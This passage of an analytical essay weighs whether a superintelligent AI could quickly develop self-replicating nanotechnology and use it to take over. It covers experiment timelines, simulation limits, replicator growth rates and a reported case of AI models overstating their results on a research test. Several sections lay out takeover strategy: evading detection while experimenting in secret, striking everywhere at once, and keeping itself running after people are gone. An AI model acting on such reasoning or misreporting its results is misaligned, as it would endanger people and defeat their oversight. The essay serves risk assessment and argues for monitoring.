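Part of this assessment is now out of date. titotal wrote that placing a single pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard, and that the field was "fairly dead". By May 2026 the Ottawa company could place carbon pairs on silicon with a success rate above 90%. The company had worked on the problem for years without publishing, and titotal's search missed the project, although Snodin had listed it in 2022. titotal was right that silicon would have been a better place to start than diamond, and Moriarty's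 remark about three-dimensional structures still holds.

The Ottawa work also shows how slow this research can be. Money and staff limited the pace, as did the physical difficulty of the work, so an AI with more money and staff might have been much faster. But the group had good theorists from the beginning and still needed many years to get from calculations to 18 carbon atoms.

### What simulation can replace

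The physical laws that govern chemistry are well known, so an AI with unlimited computing power could in principle work out how a molecular machine would behave without building it. But exact calculation is feasible only for tiny systems.

Electrons affect one another, so an exact description has to cover every combination of their positions. Suppose a simulation divides space into 10 points in each direction, which gives each electron 1,000 possible positions. Two electrons then have a million combinations, and *N* electrons have 1,000<sup>*N*</sup>. One unit of table salt has 28 electrons and therefore 10<sup>84</sup> combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

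Physicists get around this with approximations. The most popular is density functional theory, which calculates the overall density of the electrons and estimates the effect of their interactions. The cost of its simplest form grows with about the cube of the number of electrons. A more accurate method, called GW, grows with about the fourth power. titotal, whose own research uses such calculations, gives these illustrative times for a computer with 128 processor cores:

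| Electrons | Simplest density functional method | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | About 17 hours | About 2 years |
| 10,000 | About 2 years | About 19,000 years |

With a thousand times more computing power, the simpler method could handle only ten times as many electrons, and GW fewer than six times as many. A fast-thinking AI would have to wait for these calculations, as it would for laboratory experiments, unless it found better methods.

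An AI would not need to simulate every electron in a machine, though. Researchers usually apply quantum methods only to the small region where a reaction happens, and use simpler models for the rest. AI models trained on quantum calculations can extend the results to much larger structures with far less computation. But these models reproduce the errors in their training calculations, so accuracy is a harder limit to overcome than size. Even GW is off by about 8 per cent for diamond's band gap, a basic electrical property.

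Small errors in energy matter because reaction rates depend on energy exponentially. The rate of a reaction is roughly proportional to

e<sup>−*E*/*RT*</sup>

where *E* is the energy barrier and *RT* is about 2.5 kilojoules per mole at room temperature. An error of 4 kilojoules per mole is only a little over 1 per cent of the strength of a carbon–carbon bond, and chemists generally consider it very good. But it changes the predicted rate about fivefold. An error of 10 changes it about 55-fold, and an error of 20 about 3,000-fold.

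The Nanofactory Collaboration's own simulations gave conflicting results for a tool with germanium atoms that was meant to leave a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. In one study the tool failed four times out of five, while in a later and more elaborate simulation it succeeded every time. titotal was sceptical of the second result because it required the system to end up in the less stable of two states on every attempt. No experiment had settled the question. Calculation also failed to settle in advance which of two nearly equal bonds would break in the Ottawa experiments.

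Engineers can allow for errors in these calculations by using only reactions with a wide margin. If a step needs the wrong reaction's barrier to be 86 kilojoules per mole higher than the right one's, and the calculation could be off by 20, the designer can look for a calculated difference of at least 106. This would make an AI's designs much more dependable if enough reactions pass the test, but it protects only against failures that the designer has thought to calculate.

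AI is also improving the calculations. Giulia Luise and colleagues at Microsoft Research reported in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (2025) that a learned version of density functional theory calculated the energy needed to separate small molecules into atoms with an error of about 4 kilojoules per mole. This is an important advance, but a crowded reactive surface is harder to model. A superintelligence would presumably improve the calculations further, though nobody knows by how much.

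Even with perfect simulation, an AI would have to learn by observation what it was simulating. titotal gives the example of a block of silicon, whose electrical properties depend on its impurities, crystal structure and temperature, all of which someone has to measure. Many such laboratory details are never published. titotal jokingly gives the example of a colleague who keeps contaminating the samples by accident, and the builders of SpudCell had to demonstrate some of their techniques in person.

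In a separate analysis from 2023, titotal estimated a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one step of Yudkowsky's plan would need substantial experimentation. That figure is a guess, but the conclusion seems sound. How long the experiments would take remains uncertain.

### Two hundred experiments in a row

Suppose a programme needs 200 experiments, each of which takes two days and depends on the result of the one before. If a human team also spends 20 days thinking and planning for each experiment, the programme takes 4,400 days, or about 12 years. An AI that thinks 10,000 times faster cuts each 20 days of thought to about three minutes. The experiments still take 400 days. In general,

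total time = dependent rounds × (time per experiment + human thinking time ÷ speed-up)

Raising the speed-up from 10,000 to a million would save less than ten hours over the whole programme, while changing the experiments makes far more difference to the total time.

| Programme | Total time |
|---|---|
| Human team, 200 experiments in a row | About 12 years |
| AI thinking 10,000 times faster, same experiments | 400 days |
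| AI, 20 rounds of ten experiments each | 40 days |
| AI, 20 rounds, with each experiment taking two hours | Under 2 days |
| AI, 20 rounds of two days, plus three new instruments built one after another in six months each | About 19 months |
| AI, 2,000 experiments in a row | About 11 years |

An AI could cut the work to 20 rounds by running ten experiments at a time, or by needing only a tenth as many. If it did both, it would need two rounds and could finish in four days. All the inputs are invented, and no one knows the real ones. On this arithmetic, the AI could finish within a week only if it needed very few rounds and no new equipment.

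An AI could run some experiments in parallel instead of in sequence. If every experiment had four possible outcomes, it could run the next experiment for all four at the same time, before knowing which outcome was correct. Covering ten dependent steps this way would take about 350,000 experiments. A good theory would make most of them unnecessary. If the AI could predict each outcome with 90 per cent confidence, it could follow only the most likely outcome at each step and be right ten times in a row about 35 per cent of the time.

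Bootstrapping limits this approach, because some experiments need a physical product of the previous stage. The AI can't test what the second machine builds until the first machine has built the second. There might be only a few such generations, but each has to work well enough to make the next one.

Economists have a formula that helps here. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses it to study whether AI research would stall for lack of computing power. Applied to nanotechnology, it would make progress depend on thought, *L*, and experimental capacity, *K*. With equal weights,

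progress = (½*K*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*L*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

The number ρ measures how well thought can replace experiments. If ρ is below zero, there is a limit to how much thought alone can speed up progress. Unlimited thought would only double the rate of progress if ρ were −1, and would multiply it by 32 if ρ were −0.2. As ρ approaches zero, the limit disappears, and 10,000 times more thought multiplies the rate by 100. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect expect a high ρ and titotal a low one, but nobody has measured it for this kind of research.

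The AI would also need a laboratory. titotal argues that if it relies on people in existing laboratories, it can only work at their pace. To work without them, it would need a specialised automated laboratory, which people would have to build first, and titotal thinks this would probably take more than a few years. A commenter who debated this at length with titotal thought that people could simply do the physical work under the AI's direction, and that a million superintelligences with a country's cooperation might finish such a laboratory in a year or two. This seems possible with open government support, but it would be much harder for an AI working in secret.

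An AI working in secret could save time by running experiments in parallel, but this would not reduce the number of experiments that someone might notice. If each experiment had a 0.5 per cent chance of arousing suspicion, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 200 did so, whether or not they ran in parallel. The true risk could be much lower in a busy laboratory where nobody was watching for suspicious work. titotal therefore suggests monitoring for experiments by AIs, and thinks people would have a good chance of detecting and stopping an attempt.

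### Proofs and laboratories in 2026

AI is now very good at some kinds of hard thinking, and a sceptic can no longer assume that it lacks deep new ideas. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves. The models found the proof on 18 October, and a version for the proof-checking language Lean was ready the next day. *The Mathocalypse*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes an AI proof that OpenAI released the same month of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation.

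Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, though. A proof needs no samples or deliveries, and a computer can check every line, so a model can fail thousands of times and learn quickly from each failure. A model that designs a molecular machine can't reliably find out whether the design works until somebody builds it.

AI can search biological data quickly, but finding out what an enzyme does takes laboratory work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 of its Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists have adapted for editing genes. CNN reported in *Anthropic's ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) that the system's function was still unknown. A biologist also told CNN that the finding was essentially the same as unpublished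 work by a team in Copenhagen, which had shared that work with Claude.

Self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses experiments and robots carry them out, could narrow this gap. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger et al., 2020) described a robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days while looking for better catalysts. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory, had tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making protein outside cells in six rounds and had cut the cost by 40 per cent. Automation of this kind mostly allows more experiments per round, which is very useful for improving a known recipe but less useful for a chain of inventions in which each depends on the last.

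Robotic laboratories can also misidentify what they make. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that a robotic laboratory in Berkeley had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Critics re-examined the data and argued that the laboratory had found no new materials, because its software had mistaken known compounds for new ones. Nanotechnologists have the same problem when they try to work out from a blurry image which atoms are where.

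In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested something closer to invention by asking AI models to devise a method for training AI that would match a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

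All the experiments in this test ran on computers, so slow deliveries can't explain the result. The models had trouble deciding what to try and judging what they had found, and an AI would need both skills to get through a nanotechnology programme in few rounds of experiments. But this is only one task, and a superintelligence would by definition do much better, so the result is better evidence about the AI systems of 2026 than about the ones in Yudkowsky's story.

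### Forecasts

People who believed in strong nanotechnology have often expected it too soon. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive by 2010, and recalled that four years earlier Drexler had given 2015 as a rough date. The Nanofactory Collaboration hoped to finish the first three stages of its plan by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress* was more cautious, calling the timetable unpredictable because it would depend on what people chose to spend their time and money on.

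| Year of forecast | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Drexler | Around 2015 |
| 1999 | Yudkowsky | By 2010 |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky | About a week after a fast superintelligence could solve protein folding |
| 2022 | Snodin | 1–2% chance by 2040 without transformative AI |
| 2023 | titotal | At least 60 years at the 2023 rate of research, if ever |
| 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares | No date, but a superintelligence would probably not need long for testing |

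Snodin's forecast is the most detailed. He gave a 4 to 5 per cent chance that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2040. That figure includes the possibility that transformative AI, which he defines as AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, comes first. Without transformative AI, he put the chance at 1 to 2 per cent, which he called a wild guess. He thought researchers had made perhaps a tenth of the necessary progress in 35 years. He also gave a 20 to 70 per cent chance that the technology is possible at all, and his median arrival date if it is possible was 2110.

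These numbers date from 2022, and AI has advanced a lot since. Someone who now expects superintelligence within a few years should probably put the chance for 2040 well above 5 per cent. Snodin's doubt about feasibility would still apply, because even an ideal AI can't build something that physics or chemistry rules out. He thought microscope methods, including the Ottawa project, were not the most promising approach, but they have produced the clearest progress since. His definition covers soft machines as well as stiff ones, so there are more ways to meet it than there are to achieve Drexler's original design.

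The commenter who argued with titotal about *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* guessed that a million superintelligences would have about a 50 per cent chance of building some kind of very powerful nanofactory within a few years, but only about a 5 per cent chance of making it from diamondoid. The commenter reasoned that nobody knows how much research the problem needs, so a forecaster should spread the uncertainty over many powers of ten, and a million superintelligences would cover several of them. titotal doubted that anyone could assemble enough experimental equipment on Earth in a year without already having nanotechnology. Both described their numbers as guesses.

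The commenter also argued that titotal's reasoning would have failed in 1600, when flying machines looked hopeless. titotal replied that a forecast of "at least 100 years" would have been correct. But the commenter thought a century in 1600 was equivalent to roughly three years today, because the world economy took about 600 years to double then and takes about 20 now. Economic growth is a loose guide to the speed of one line of research, since many laboratory steps, such as growing cells, take about the same time however rich the world is.

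Work on strong nanotechnology is still at an early stage. Contrary Research quotes Drexler in 2022 as saying that people were still building the tools they would need to make the next tools. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) calls scaling up a huge barrier, because larger structures have more points of failure. AI could help with both problems, but each adds rounds of physical testing.

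If strong nanotechnology is possible, a superintelligence would very likely reach it much sooner than people would. A week looks like the extreme case, since it would require simulations that are nearly always right and instruments that all exist already. Several months to a decade or more fits the evidence better, and Treder and Phoenix, in *Small Machines, Big Choices*, rightly treat development time as a major variable in assessing the risk. The estimate could also shrink before any superintelligence arrives, because companies are already building automated laboratories for ordinary research. In posing the dilemma, titotal assumes that an AI would have to get such a laboratory built for it.

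## How fast self-replicating machines could multiply

The fourth premise of the rapid-attack argument is that replicators would multiply quickly once the first one is built, however long that takes. A few machines would copy themselves, the copies would do the same, and within days there would be enough to have significant effects everywhere.

### Ninety-nine doublings

If every machine builds one copy of itself in a fixed time, a single machine becomes

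*N* = 2<sup>*t* / doubling time</sup>

machines after a time *t*. In *Engines of Creation* Drexler used a doubling time of 1,000 seconds, about 17 minutes. A passage quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives his reasoning. He added up the arms, tape readers and computer that a flexible replicator would need, rounded the total up generously to a billion atoms, and assumed that the machine could place a million atoms a second. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, one replicator would have become more than 68 billion. The machines would weigh a tonne in less than a day and more than the Earth in less than two, if their bottle of chemicals hadn't run dry long before.

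The carbon in living things is a more useful endpoint for this calculation than the mass of the Earth. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates this carbon at about 550 billion tonnes, or 5.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> kilograms, four-fifths of it in plants. A machine the size of a small bacterium weighs about 10<sup>−15</sup> kilograms, so it and its copies would reach that mass after log<sub>2</sub>(5.5 × 10<sup>29</sup>), or about 99, doublings.

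| Doubling time | All 99 doublings | The last ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds | 27.5 hours | 2.8 hours |
| One hour | 4 days | 10 hours |
| One day | 99 days | 10 days |

How long the machines would take to consume Earth's biomass depends almost entirely on their doubling time. Bar-On and colleagues think their estimate of total biomass could be off by a factor of 1.7, which would change the time by less than one doubling. Starting with a thousand machines instead of one reduces the number of doublings by only ten. The last ten doublings also produce 99.9 per cent of the machines, so someone monitoring forest loss would notice very little until near the end.

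### The sunlight limit

These times assume that energy never runs short. Turning carbon dioxide into a kilogram of diamond takes about 33 megajoules, according to Freitas (2000) in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. ("Ecophagy" is his word for replicators consuming the biosphere.) At that rate, making 5.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> kilograms would take 1.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> joules.

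About 1.75 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight fall on the Earth. The job would take 26 days if a little under half of this, 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> watts, reached the surface and machines covering the whole planet, including the oceans, stored 10 per cent of it in their products. It would take much longer under less favourable assumptions.

| Area covered | Energy per kilogram | Time |
|---|---|---|
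| Whole surface | 33 MJ | 26 days |
| Whole surface | 100 MJ | 80 days |
| Land only | 33 MJ | 3 months |
| Land only | 100 MJ | 9 months |

Sunlight also limits how fast a single machine can copy itself, because it has to collect enough energy to build another. Under the same assumptions, each square metre of machine stores energy at about 16 watts. A flat machine one micrometre thick, with twice the density of water, would need about 70 minutes to collect the energy in its own structure. A machine one millimetre thick would need seven weeks. The If Anyone Builds It supplement predicts tiny factories that double every hour, which is about right for a solar-powered machine one micrometre thick. Drexler's figure of 1,000 seconds would require a machine less than a quarter of a micrometre thick.

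Exponential growth ends when the machines start to shade one another. A layer one micrometre thick over the whole planet would weigh about a billion tonnes, and one machine could multiply into that mass in 90 doublings, or a little over four days. The other nine doublings would take nearly all of the remaining four weeks, because the machines could no longer get more power by multiplying.

### Waste heat

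Machines that got their energy from plants would not be limited by the rate at which sunlight arrives. Freitas estimates that the plants on a typical square metre of land contain about 100 megajoules of usable chemical energy, at least ten times as much as visible sunlight delivers there in a clear eight-hour day. The machines would also have enough oxygen, since burning the entire biosphere would use only about 0.5 per cent of the oxygen in the air.

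But machines that consumed plants would release the plants' stored energy as heat. Drexler estimated that ordinary, wasteful molecular manufacturing would give off about 100 megajoules per kilogram of product. Wood holds about 19 megajoules per kilogram, so such machines would have to burn several times as much wood as they built into copies. Roughly a quarter of the carbon would end up in machines, and the rest would go into the air as carbon dioxide.

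Freitas calculated how hot the planet would get. A warm surface radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, *T*, so for the whole Earth

sunlight absorbed + waste heat = 2.8 × 10<sup>7</sup> × *T*<sup>4</sup> watts

This calculation leaves out greenhouse gases and gives the Earth a temperature of 281 K (8 °C) without any machines. The maximum temperature chosen limits how much heat the machines can give off per second, and therefore how fast they can work. Once they reach that limit, each doubling takes about twice as long as the one before. In one of Freitas's examples, machines that copy themselves in 100 seconds reach the limit when they have converted 0.001 per cent of living matter, and the remaining 17 doublings take seven months.

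Freitas's best-known result is that replicators would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere if they warmed the planet by only about 4 °C. That time covers only the last doubling, and by his own rule the whole process would take twice as long. The larger problem is that Drexler's figure of 100 megajoules is for a kilogram of finished product, but Freitas's times can be reproduced only if he multiplied it by the mass of all living matter, including the water. The table below compares his figures with those the same formula gives for 5.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> kilograms of product.

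| Mean surface temperature | Freitas: last doubling only | Recalculated: whole heat-limited period |
|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12 °C) | 19 months | 2 months |
| 300 K (27 °C) | 4 months | 12 days |
| 373 K (100 °C) | 12 days | under 2 days |

Heat would therefore still slow wasteful machines considerably, though much less than Freitas thought, and it would barely slow efficient ones. Drexler suggested that nearly reversible chemistry might one day waste only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which would cut the two months to about an hour and a half. Freitas knew of no design that could do this, and thought it especially unlikely in a machine that had to digest every kind of living thing.

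Freitas argued that if machines burned the biosphere, most of the heat would stay where they were, in vegetation surrounded by still air. If the heat were mixed into the oceans instead, it would warm them by only about a hundredth of a degree. Solar-powered machines would add much less heat, because most of the sunlight they used would have warmed the ground anyway. An infrared satellite would detect them only if they darkened the surface considerably.

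### Elements, distance and bad copies

A shortage of the right elements can also slow replication. Freitas compared published designs for diamond-like machine parts with the composition of the human body and found that sulphur was the scarcest element relative to demand. The designs contain 4 to 8 per cent sulphur and the body about 0.2 per cent, so gathering enough could make copying up to 41 times slower. At that limit, a doubling time of 1,000 seconds would become about 11 hours. The shortage depends on those designs, however, and a designer who expected it could use less sulphur.

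Distance also limits growth, and is harder to design around. A population spreading from one place can grow only as fast as its edge advances. If the population doubled every 1,000 seconds, its edge would have to move at 10 metres a second to keep up once the consumed area reached a radius of about 29 kilometres. That speed is roughly the average wind speed, and Freitas thought it was also near the top speed for a microscopic flying machine. From then on the radius would grow steadily instead of exponentially, and the edge would take more than three weeks to reach the far side of the world. An attacker could avoid most of this delay by releasing machines in many places at once. Freitas's estimate falls to six hours with 10,000 evenly spaced release sites and to 40 minutes with a million, but the attacker would first have to deliver machines to all those sites.

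Faulty copies slow growth only moderately, provided they do nothing worse than fail to work. If a share *q* of new machines work, the population multiplies by 1 + *q* in each cycle. About four in five copies made by Drexler's small assembler would be perfect, so 99 doublings would take 117 cycles rather than 99. If only half the copies worked, they would take 169.

Faults that a copy passes on are more serious because they can build up over generations. A molecular machine could check its instructions before copying them, and its atoms would not wear down as a drill bit does. But a fault that made the machine copy itself faster would still spread.

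### Plankton, dust and lichen

Freitas worked through several other ways for replicators to grow, partly to see whether anyone would notice in time.

"Grey plankton" are hypothetical self-replicating machines that would multiply on the seabed, taking carbon from methane and dissolved carbon dioxide, and then come ashore. The sea holds more than ten times as much carbon as living things. Freitas calculated that the machines would noticeably warm the bottom 100 metres of water when they weighed only 20,000 tonnes worldwide. This can't be right, because it assumes heat moves through seawater only by conduction. The warming he describes would need 0.005 watts per square metre, but elsewhere in the paper he gives the natural heat flow from the Earth's interior as ten times that. By his method, the natural flow would already warm the bottom water by 10 °C. Currents carry that heat away, and they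 would carry away the machines' heat too.

"Grey lichen" would grow on bare rock, using minerals and sunlight. Freitas found it would need about 2.6 years to match the mass of all living things, even if it started evenly spread over every continent. He thought regular soil sampling would almost certainly detect it early.

"Grey dust" is the fastest of these scenarios. The machines would float in the air, run on sunlight and build copies of themselves from carbon dioxide, water vapour, nitrogen and oxygen. Freitas estimated that they could block out the sun in two days. Three and a half hours before the sky went completely dark, it would be only 1 per cent darker than normal, although better dust monitors might give an earlier warning. Growth would then slow because the machines would shade one another, and they would take another 72 days to use up the rest of the carbon in the air.

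The If Anyone Builds It supplement cites this calculation as showing that the machines could black out the sky in under three days "while also consuming the entire biosphere". But Freitas's dust takes its carbon from the air, not from living things, though plants would soon die without sunlight.

The supplement also criticises Freitas for combining assumptions that are conservative in different directions, so his results are neither an upper nor a lower limit. It objects in particular to his assumption that one radiation hit would disable a machine, which led him to wrap each machine in a graphite shield against ultraviolet light. The shield makes up about 99 per cent of the machine's volume, and bigger machines take longer to copy. Freitas also tried a version that could survive 100 broken bonds, but its radius was only about a quarter smaller. With no shield, his formula gives about 11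 hours to full darkness instead of two days.

The supplement's criticism is fair, but other assumptions make the dust too fast. The two-day figure needs more than 500 watts of light per square metre, day and night. Freitas's range was 100 to 400 watts, and the lower end is closer to an average that includes nights and clouds. At 100 watts the formula gives about 11 days, even if we generously assume the dust is already wherever it needs to be.

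Its own guess is that the physical limit for consuming the biosphere, starting from one replicator, might be three hours or 30 days, and is almost certainly not three years. Thirty days fits the sunlight calculation well. To finish in three hours, extraordinarily efficient machines would have to copy themselves in about 100 seconds and cross half the globe at an average of about 1,850 metres a second, over five times the speed of sound. Freitas's highest speed, for replicators that joined together into larger aircraft, was 1,000 metres a second. A rocket could go fast enough, but the replicators would have to build one first.

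Freitas called for continuous infrared monitoring of the Earth's surface by satellite, direct sampling of land, sea and air for replicators, and a moratorium on building replicators that could forage for themselves. He thought very slow replicators might escape thermal detection, but they would take many years to do their damage, and plants might grow back as fast as the machines ate them. To outpace regrowth, the replicators would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of all living matter each year.

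In *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), the cryptographer Hal Finney thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers in his paper to a debate that had mostly lacked them, but he had several concerns. The numbers are still useful, mainly because they are explicit enough for others to find the mistakes.

### An attack would need far less

Most of these limits apply to replacing the biosphere, which an attacker may not need to do. Placing one machine on every square metre of the Earth's surface would take about 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> machines. Starting from one machine, reaching that number takes 49 doublings, and at 10<sup>−15</sup> kilograms each, the machines would weigh half a kilogram altogether. Building them at 100 megajoules per kilogram would release about as much heat as burning a litre and a half of petrol. Satellites would not detect that heat, and neither limited sunlight nor scarce sulphur would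 slow production.

Freitas described an attack in which replicators multiply as quietly as possible, then stop copying and start destroying. He thought defenders would lose most of their advantages once the destruction began, so they should aim to catch the replicators while they were still multiplying, which would take extensive surveillance. A small stock released in one place would still need weeks to spread around the world on the wind. The machines would also have to survive and copy themselves outdoors, and the chemical objections are strongest against machines that can do this. A tiny population could not replace power stations or chip factories without growing much larger.

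### Bacteria, flies and factories

Living things are self-replicating machines that already exist, so their doubling times are possible. The table covers living things and several designs, and gives the time each would take to multiply a millionfold (20 doublings).

| Replicator | Doubling time | Millionfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas's smallest replicator (design) | 100 seconds | 33 minutes |
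| Drexler's 1986 replicator (design) | 1,000 seconds | 5.6 hours |
| Fastest bacteria, well fed | 15–20 minutes | 5–7 hours |
| Fastest algae | just over 2 hours | under 2 days |
| Many other algae | 10–20 hours | 8–17 days |
| Fruit flies | 1–3 days | 3–9 weeks |
| Carl Feynman's Autofac (design) | 5 weeks | 2 years |
| Rats | 6 weeks | 2.3 years |
| Robot factories (estimate) | about a year | 20 years |

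Drexler's figure is close to what bacteria achieve, so the speed is plausible. But bacteria grow that fast only in warm, nutrient-rich conditions, and never for long. A replicator consuming the biosphere would also have to eat everything in it, which no bacterium can do.

Larger replicators tend to copy themselves more slowly. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that copying time rises roughly with the fourth root of mass, so a replicator 16 times heavier takes about twice as long. NASA's 1980s design for a 100-tonne factory on the Moon that would copy itself in a year lies close to this trend, but unbuilt designs are weak evidence for a law of growth.

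In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024), the engineer Carl Feynman estimated the doubling time of a much smaller factory. His "Autofac" is an automated machine shop that would fit in a metal box a metre on each side. He estimated that a machinist would need about a year to build a complete machine shop. Tools at a fifth of the usual size work about five times faster, and a robot that never rests does four times as much work. Feynman then doubled the time to allow for the robot being clumsy, which gives a tenth of a year, or five weeks.

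The year of work is the least well supported number. A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* guessed that copying everything a machine shop can make would take about five years, which would lengthen the five weeks to six months. Tools could also lose precision with each generation. A 1 per cent loss per generation would make errors about 50 per cent larger after 43 generations, and a 10 per cent loss would make them 60 times larger. Asked about this, Feynman replied that engineers learned between 1750 and 1840 to make precise tools with less precise ones, and that an Autofac could use the same methods in each generation.

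The Autofac can't make its own electronics. Feynman imagined a thousand of them on Baffin Island after one year and a billion after three, using local iron ore and wind power. But each new machine would need about a kilogram of parts from outside, or a million tonnes for a billion machines. At 3 kilowatts each, a billion machines would use roughly as much electricity as the world does now. For most of that growth, the machines could multiply only as fast as other factories could make those parts, especially the electronics.

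Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how AI could speed up physical production, avoids this problem by looking at the whole industrial system. American manufacturing produces goods worth about half its physical capital each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Forethought expects AI to shorten this to about one year, and to keep shortening it as robots get cheaper to make. It estimates that the doubling time would halve after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Taking three as a middle value, the first three doublings would take three years and the next three would take a year and a half. If this pattern continued, the total would never exceed six years, however many doublings there were. A slow start would therefore not rule out very fast growth later.

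Doubling times can't shrink below some physical limit, which Forethought puts at days or weeks, based on how fast flies and rats multiply. A commenter on the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* argued that solar power sets a much slower limit, because a panel has to run for some time before it has produced the energy needed to make another. Someone else replied that duckweed, which also runs on sunlight, can double in a day or two. The reply is right about what physics allows, but the first robot factories would have to use something like today's panels, which take longer than duckweed to capture the energy needed to make a copy.

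A head start also matters much more for slow replicators. Starting with a thousand machines instead of one would save less than three hours for a nanomachine with a 1,000-second doubling time, but almost a year for the Autofac. An AI relying on robot factories would therefore save a lot of time by getting people to build the first few thousand.

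## Whether strong nanotechnology would be decisive, and whether an AI needs it

The last premise of the rapid-attack argument is that whoever first controlled enormous numbers of replicating machines could defeat all their rivals combined. An AI with such machines would still have to use them to take control of the world, and then keep itself running. An AI that could do both without strong nanotechnology would be dangerous even if all of Drexler's critics are right.

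### Two jobs for one technology

In Yudkowsky's argument, the AI uses nanotechnology both to remove the people who might stop it and to replace the power stations, chip factories and repair crews that keep it running. Many other technologies might achieve the first, but very few could achieve the second.

Some readers have suggested that Yudkowsky talk about engineered pandemics instead of nanotechnology, because most people find them easier to believe in. He replied that pandemics can't replace nanotechnology in his argument, because a superintelligence needs its own manufacturing before it makes sense to kill the people who keep its computers running. His own example from existing biology was that an AI could repurpose algae to build enough computing hardware to run it after people were gone. He also worried that talk of pandemics would make people imagine a film in which the survivors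 track down the AI and win.

People disagree about how hard the second job would be. One suggestion is that an AI could survive on leftover hardware. Solar panels last about 30 years and well-kept chips may last for decades, so a single solar-powered computer with two remote-controlled robots might collect more chips and panels, build more robots from spare parts, and slowly regain the ability to make chips. The AI could use slower and simpler chip-making methods than today's industry because it would have no competitors to undercut. Sceptics answer that power grids would fail within days or weeks without staff, and that robots wear out and depend on parts from all over the world.

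Much of this dispute depends on how much computing power the AI needs. An ordinary 400-watt solar panel averages perhaps 70 watts over day and night. An AI that ran on one 700-watt chip would need about ten panels, which a robot could take from a single roof. An AI that needed a 100-megawatt data centre would require about 1.4 million panels, plus cooling and a lot of wiring. Yudkowsky thinks that a moderately intelligent AI could not rebuild a collapsed economy with existing robots, but that a superintelligence probably could. An early, only slightly superhuman AI would therefore risk the most by attacking too soon.

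### The case for a decisive first move

An AI is most vulnerable before it acts, because other people own the buildings that house its computers and can cut the power. If it can build up its forces secretly, its opponents won't know to respond. It would also want to strike everywhere at once, since any country that survived the first few hours might bomb data centres or turn to an AI of its own. Microscopic weapons would help with both secrecy and a simultaneous attack, because half a kilogram of them might be enough to cover the Earth's surface thinly.

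The third part of the case is that a short lead would be enough. If two groups grow at the same rate and one starts earlier, the leader's advantage is

2<sup>lead ÷ doubling time</sup>

until one of them runs short of energy or materials.

| Doubling time | Advantage from a one-week lead | Advantage from a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | The leader reaches physical limits first | The leader reaches physical limits first |
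| One day | 128 times as much | The leader reaches physical limits first |
| Five weeks | 15 per cent more | About 37 times as much |
| One year | 1 per cent more | 41 per cent more |

A lead of a week would be overwhelming with machines that double every day, and hardly noticeable with robot factories that double every year.

Yudkowsky discussed a lead of this kind in a blog debate with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in late 2008. The debate was later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky imagined a hundred groups working on self-replicating nanotechnology, one of which succeeds a week before the rest. He pointed out that replicators are not weapons, and that their owner would still need arms, surveillance or some other means of governing, all of which take a lot of engineering. Unless the designs already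 existed, a week might be far too short.

He illustrated the point with time travel. Someone who received a modern computer in 1950 could not use it to take over the world, because nobody could make more without today's chip factories. Someone who received a nanofactory might manage it if it came with a library of tested designs.

A superintelligence might write the library in advance, but it would also have to get the designs working. Yudkowsky thought Drexler's assumptions in *Nanosystems* were properly cautious except about debugging, where Drexler assumed that a broken part fails at once, visibly and without side effects. Debugging would be especially hard for a surprise attack on the whole world, because the attacker can't rehearse it at full scale without giving it away. An AI could test the weapons in small numbers and leave a wide margin for failure, but if the first strike only partly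 worked, people would know they were under attack.

### One project against the world economy

Hanson doubted that any single project could outgrow everyone else. He asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that plans to use its tools to make better tools, keeping all the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. Few investors would believe such a plan, and Hanson asked why anyone should believe the same story about an AI.

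Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was years ahead in arguably the most important technology of the century, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that building useful tools takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

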